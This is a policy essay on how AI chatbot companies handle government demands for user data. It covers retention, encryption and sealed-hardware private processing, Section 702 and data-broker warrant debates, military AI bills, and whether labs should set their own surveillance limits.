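A company can't hand over user data it has deleted. If someone has used a chatbot every day for two years, a company that keeps everything could give the police 730 days of conversations, while one that deletes chats after 30 days could give them about 4 per cent as much. Investigations often begin weeks after a crime, so the most relevant chats might already be gone.

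Short retention doesn't protect the most recent month of data, and police can stop a company from deleting that data with a preservation request. A court can also suspend deletion for nearly all users, as one did in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI. Companies mostly enforce their own retention limits, though the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that keeps data it promised to delete.

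Deleting chats after 30 days would inconvenience users, who would lose their history and the chatbot's memory of what they told it. It could also reduce safety. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account about eight months before the attack. If it had erased her chats after 30 days, it couldn't have gone back to them when it loosened its criteria for telling the police. A company could reduce this risk by keeping only the chats its reviewers have flagged, though those are also the chats that police would most like to see.

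### Encryption with keys the company doesn't hold

Encryption can limit what messaging apps are able to hand over in response to legal demands. When a grand jury subpoenaed Signal in October 2026, the company could provide only the account's creation time and the date it last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Apple, by contrast, holds the keys to much of what its customers store, so it lists photos, email and device backups among the things a FISA order can require.

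Encryption under the user's own key can protect saved chats, but not a prompt while the model is answering it. Signal can deliver a message without reading it, but a chatbot company has to run a model on the prompt, and ordinary models need readable text. The company also has account details and connection records, and a user who loses the key may lose every saved conversation.

### One prompt, two services

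Private processing is meant to protect the prompt while the model runs. The company runs the model inside sealed hardware that its own administrators aren't supposed to be able to inspect.

Suppose a hospital clerk asks a chatbot whether she can report false billing without losing her job. Before sending the question, her phone checks what software the server is running. A chip in the server sends a signed fingerprint of the software, and the phone compares it with a public log of approved versions. If it matches one, the phone encrypts the question so that only the sealed server can decrypt it. The server runs the model, encrypts the answer for her phone, and erases both the question and the answer.

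| Where the question is | Who can read it in an ordinary service | Who can read it with private processing |
|---|---|---|
| Her phone | The clerk, and anyone who unlocks the phone | The same people |
| The internet connection | Nobody, though her network provider can see which service she uses | Nobody; some designs also use a relay to hide her internet address from the AI company |
| The company's outer servers | The company | Nobody, because the servers only pass on encrypted text |
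| The machine running the model | The company, if it keeps logs or lets staff inspect the machine | Nobody, if the seal holds |
| Safety review | Staff, if a filter flags the chat | Nobody, unless the software is designed to send flagged chats out |
| Storage | The company, and police with a warrant | Only the clerk, if the history stays on her phone or under her key |

Police would get very little from a warrant served on the second company. They could still search her phone, which is how they got many of the chat logs in known court cases.

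A government could also order the company to install software that copies prompts. The public log makes this hard to do secretly, because researchers can see when a new version appears, but it doesn't prevent an open order. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users after the UK government demanded access to encrypted data. Attackers can also breach the sealed processors. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secrets from several makers' processors with equipment costing under $1,000. It requires physical access to the server, which the AI company or its data centre has.

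How well private processing protects anyone therefore depends on how a company implements it, as Abdalla notes.

### Which products offer it, and what happens to abuse detection

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its phones. Meta launched Private Processing in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries, and Google launched Private AI Compute that November for some features of its Pixel phones. All three companies started with features of a phone or messaging app, where people share less than in long chatbot conversations.

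Confer, a chatbot from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, uses sealed hardware for whole conversations. Lumo, from the Swiss company Proton, encrypts saved chats with keys Proton doesn't hold, but its servers decrypt each prompt to answer it. People can also run a downloaded model on their own computer without involving any company, though models that fit on a laptop are much weaker than the best ones.

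For most people, ChatGPT and Claude work like the ordinary service in the table. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it planned to encrypt ChatGPT messages on users' devices so that even its own staff couldn't read them. Contractors were still rating real conversations in 2026, so the encryption had evidently not reached everyone.

Sealing every chat would end much of the abuse detection that labs now do. If chats had been sealed, OpenAI's reviewers could not have read Darren Zhou's plans to harm his former girlfriend, and its investigators could not have described the Chinese police campaign against dissidents. A company could still run filters inside the sealed machine to block dangerous requests, but blocking a request would not warn the person in danger.

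OpenAI planned to have automated systems look for serious misuse and pass only the most serious cases to a small team of reviewers. This seems a sensible compromise, but a government could ask the company to widen the search from murder threats to drug sales or protests. Publishing the software would help, because outsiders could see when the company changed it. They would have more trouble working out what a changed filter looks for, since a filter built on a language model doesn't contain a readable list of forbidden subjects.

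Private processing could also make government misuse harder to detect. If an agency were the customer, the sealed hardware would hide the agency's prompts from the lab, just as it hides the clerk's question from the police.

### Limits on what agencies do with models

Limiting government use is difficult in a different way because the agency already has both the data and the model. The table compares four ways to restrain the agency.

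| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it misses | Who enforces it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract limits | Uses that both sides clearly agreed to forbid | Other suppliers, disputed words and violations nobody sees | The company, by suing or withdrawing | Lost sales, and possibly retaliation |
| Technical limits | Bulk requests, even if each one looks harmless | Models the agency runs without the limits | Whoever controls the settings | Delays and mistaken refusals in urgent work |
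| Audit by cleared reviewers | Nothing in advance, though the risk of exposure may deter | Rare abuses and anything missing from the logs | An inspector general or another watchdog | Scarce staff with clearances, and some risk of leaks |
| Statute | Whatever it clearly forbids, whoever supplies the model | Activities outside its definitions | Courts, Congress and inspectors general | Slow negotiation, and rules that are hard to correct |

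Contracts are the quickest safeguard to write, but outsiders often can't tell how anyone would enforce them. Lawfare points out that OpenAI never said what type of contract it signed with the Pentagon, and the type affects which procurement rules apply. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, an Oxford University commentary, Brianna Rosen argues that contracts cannot substitute for proper governance and notes that Congress had no oversight of OpenAI's negotiations.

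Technical limits could catch what a model's training misses, because software around the model can count requests. It could stop after searches on 100 people, for example, until a lawyer approves the search and enters a case number. But an agency could switch off a counter it controlled, and the Pentagon would see one run by the company as another veto by a supplier. The government and the company might both accept a counter controlled by an inspector general's office. The chips used for private processing could prove to that office which version of the counter was running without revealing any prompts.

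Auditors don't need to read everything to find a large programme. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves forbidden surveillance, and that reviewers recognise it when they see it. The chance that a random sample of *n* sessions contains at least one example is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If one session in 1,000 is improper, a random sample of about 3,000 gives reviewers a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 100,000 is improper, they need about 300,000. Random audits are therefore much better at finding mass surveillance than at catching an analyst who looks up a former wife. They also require complete logs, and an agency that wanted to hide a programme would try to keep it off the logged system.

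The bigger problem is finding auditors whom the government can't remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed many inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. That month he also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal watchdog that reviews Section 702, which left it without a quorum. Outside reviewers with security clearances would be harder to dismiss, but the government could still revoke their clearances. OpenAI's new embedded assessors are a partial model, although their published assignments don't include government contracts.

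### Warrants for searches and purchased data

US law does not generally require government agencies to get a warrant before buying data about Americans. In April 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. It would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. A newer bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would address data purchases and warrantless searches. The voting rights campaigner LaTosha Brown (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat*. The bill had not become law as of 9 December 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

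Support for closing the gap crosses party lines. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argues that AI makes it more important to close the "data broker loophole". Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans. Laperruque adds that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking the purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and that no independent court has ruled on them.

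Security officials reply that it makes little sense to forbid American agencies from buying what foreign governments can buy. This argument was stronger before 2024, when Congress barred brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also leaves out the fact that a foreign government can't arrest a protester in Ohio. But a warrant rule would hinder agencies that use bought internet records to trace hackers, because they often don't know whom they are looking for and so can't show probable cause about anyone. Congress could make an exception for cybersecurity, though it would have to stop agencies from using the same records for other purposes.

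The dispute over searches of the Section 702 database is more urgent, because current approvals expire in March 2027. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212 to 212 vote. ABC News' *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA* (2026) reports that the House rejected even a short extension of the law in June 2026. Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge in November that he had never felt so close to real reform.

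The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress that month to ask for renewal. They warned that delay would endanger people in the United States and troops abroad. The government also says that more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief, his intelligence summary, relies on Section 702. That is a good argument for keeping the programme, but it has little bearing on whether agencies should need a warrant to search the data for Americans, because they could still collect and read foreigners' messages without one.

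The workload is a better argument against requiring a warrant. If the FBI had needed one for every term it used to search for US persons in 2025, there would have been roughly twelve times as many cases as there were targets of individual FISA orders. Exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent would reduce that number.

AI could also make such a warrant rule easy to avoid. *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance*, by the journalist James Ball (2026), quotes Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center on how this might work. The present limits apply when someone searches for an American by name, phone number or similar detail. If an agency instead had a model analyse the whole database, officials could argue that they hadn't searched for any American. An analyst might ask which people in the messages oppose a new pipeline and get a list of Americans without typing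 a name. A court might reject that argument, but Congress could avoid the question by requiring a warrant whenever officials ask a system to pick out or profile Americans, however they word the request.

Congress could renew Section 702 without any of these safeguards. Ball reported on 9 December that the White House and Republican leaders wanted to put the renewal into a package with the annual defence bill, a farm bill and temporary government funding. The 8 December draft of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), already contains a water resources act and a forests act. EFF's Matthew Guariglia (2026) opposes bundling the renewal this way in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* because members can hardly vote against the whole package.

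If Congress renewed the law for six months, collection could continue for 18 months, because the FISA court could approve a new one-year certification on the last day. Goitein expects reformers to lose their leverage during that time, since congressional leaders rarely allow votes on surveillance unless a power is about to expire.

### Bills on military AI

In March 2026, U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced the most direct response to the Anthropic dispute, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. The bill would limit the Defense Department's use of AI, and her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) lists domestic mass surveillance among three prohibited uses. Senator Adam Schiff was writing a bill on surveillance and autonomous weapons at the same time, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026).

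The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and that it already complied with Slotkin's limits, according to a report republished by Newswav. If so, a statute would place little new burden on the department. But to be useful, it would have to name the practices it forbids, such as profiling Americans from purchased records.

In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a broader framework that would also bar mass domestic surveillance (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026). She had no co-sponsors at first and planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill (Defense One, *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, 2026).

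MeriTalk describes another bill whose limits would apply when the Pentagon helps other federal agencies, for instance if ICE asked an Army unit to run a search. The bill would also give staff confidential and anonymous ways to report misuse of AI. But it forbids acquiring personal data "in violation of federal privacy protections", and the government maintains that its purchases of such data do not violate those protections.

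Slotkin told NOTUS in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that she expected her bill to be part of the Senate committee's defence bill from the start. The committee mostly used a different Democratic proposal, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the resulting protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the rival Democratic bills. The committee's draft would also create a register of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, but an unlawful surveillance programme might never appear in it because the model would be doing what its users wanted. The House and Senate were still negotiating the final defence bill on 9 December.

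Other lawmakers want to limit collection itself. Ludwig (2026), in *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras*, describes rival proposals on a widely used brand of roadside camera that records passing cars. An agency can't use a model to analyse journeys that nobody recorded, so such laws would work whichever model the agency used. But police would also lose records that help them find stolen cars and suspects.

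People may struggle to go to court to enforce any limits Congress passes. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their messages. A new law could require agencies to notify people after a search, or give an independent body the right to sue.

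### What company boards could change

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) now mainly oversees model development and releases, but OpenAI could also give it authority over government contracts and data demands. The committee could then block a sale to an intelligence agency before the agency came to depend on the model. OpenAI received about 30 data demands a week in early 2026, too many for the committee to review each one. The committee could instead set the policy and review only unusual demands, such as a reverse prompt search or a request covering hundreds of accounts.

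The Foundation's board could probably make this change itself, and the attorneys general could help enforce it if OpenAI added it to its agreements with them. The main drawbacks would be slower sales and the need for members who can read classified contracts. Paul Nakasone is the member with the most experience of such documents, but he also has the most obvious conflict of interest.

A recusal rule would address that conflict. Nakasone could answer the committee's technical questions about a sale to the NSA or Cyber Command, then leave before it discussed the decision. The SSC appears to have five members. If so, his absence would leave two who sit on the company's board and two who don't, so the company's directors could no longer outvote the others. The committee would lose some expertise, and the rule wouldn't prevent private conversations. OpenAI could at least publish how many decisions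 each director withdrew from.

Cooling-off periods restrict former officials before they join a company's board. Existing law bars retired generals of Nakasone's rank from lobbying the Defense Department for two years, but it let him join OpenAI four months after retiring. A one-year ban on working for companies that sell to an official's old agency would have kept him out until early 2025 and would keep former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll out until September 2027.

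The research on lobbyists gives some support to such a delay, because contacts lose value as colleagues leave. But a delay wouldn't change anyone's opinions about surveillance, and it would keep counterintelligence experts away from labs that foreign spies are trying to enter. A ban on board seats and sales jobs, with an exception for internal security work, would avoid most of the second problem. Any lab could adopt this ban immediately, but Congress would have to pass it to bind every company.

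Fuller transparency reports would be the easiest reform. OpenAI and Anthropic could break their totals down by country and outcome, and count reverse prompt searches, gag orders and their own referrals to police. Asare-Kyei also wants to know how often governments press companies to change what their chatbots say, which the current reports barely reveal. A company could delay publishing very small figures so that a count of one didn't alert a suspect. These reports cover only demands for data, so labs would also need to publish their government contract terms.

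### Should companies set limits at all?

The strongest objection to contractual limits is that voters can't remove Dario Amodei or Sam Altman, as they can a government whose surveillance they dislike. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance can also refuse to help with something that most voters support. AFPI's Joel Thayer made this argument against Anthropic, and some critics of the Pentagon agree that legislatures should decide. Laperruque wants public debate to settle these issues instead of "opaque contract provisions". Guariglia told a House subcommittee that governments should not adopt powerful AI without clear safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*).

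Amodei replies that some AI surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology. Slotkin said much the same to Pentagon officials at a Senate hearing: "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law." She blamed Congress rather than the department. Lawmakers first introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Agencies were still buying data without warrants in 2026.

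But Congress sometimes chooses not to act. In 2024, members debated requiring a warrant for Section 702 searches, rejected the requirement on a tie vote and renewed the law. A company that bans such searches overrides a decision by elected representatives. It has a better case for banning the use of language models to analyze purchased data in bulk, which Congress has never specifically approved. The Pentagon's demand that companies allow any lawful use didn't come from Congress either. Hegseth imposed it through an internal strategy, and his successor could withdraw it the same way.

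A lab could answer much of the democratic objection by writing its surveillance limits to expire once Congress passes a law on the same subject. Such an expiry would be harder to justify for limits that protect people outside the United States. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, and the warrant requirement that civil liberties groups want from Congress would protect only Americans. Because foreigners can't vote for Congress, a company's limit may be the only one that protects them.
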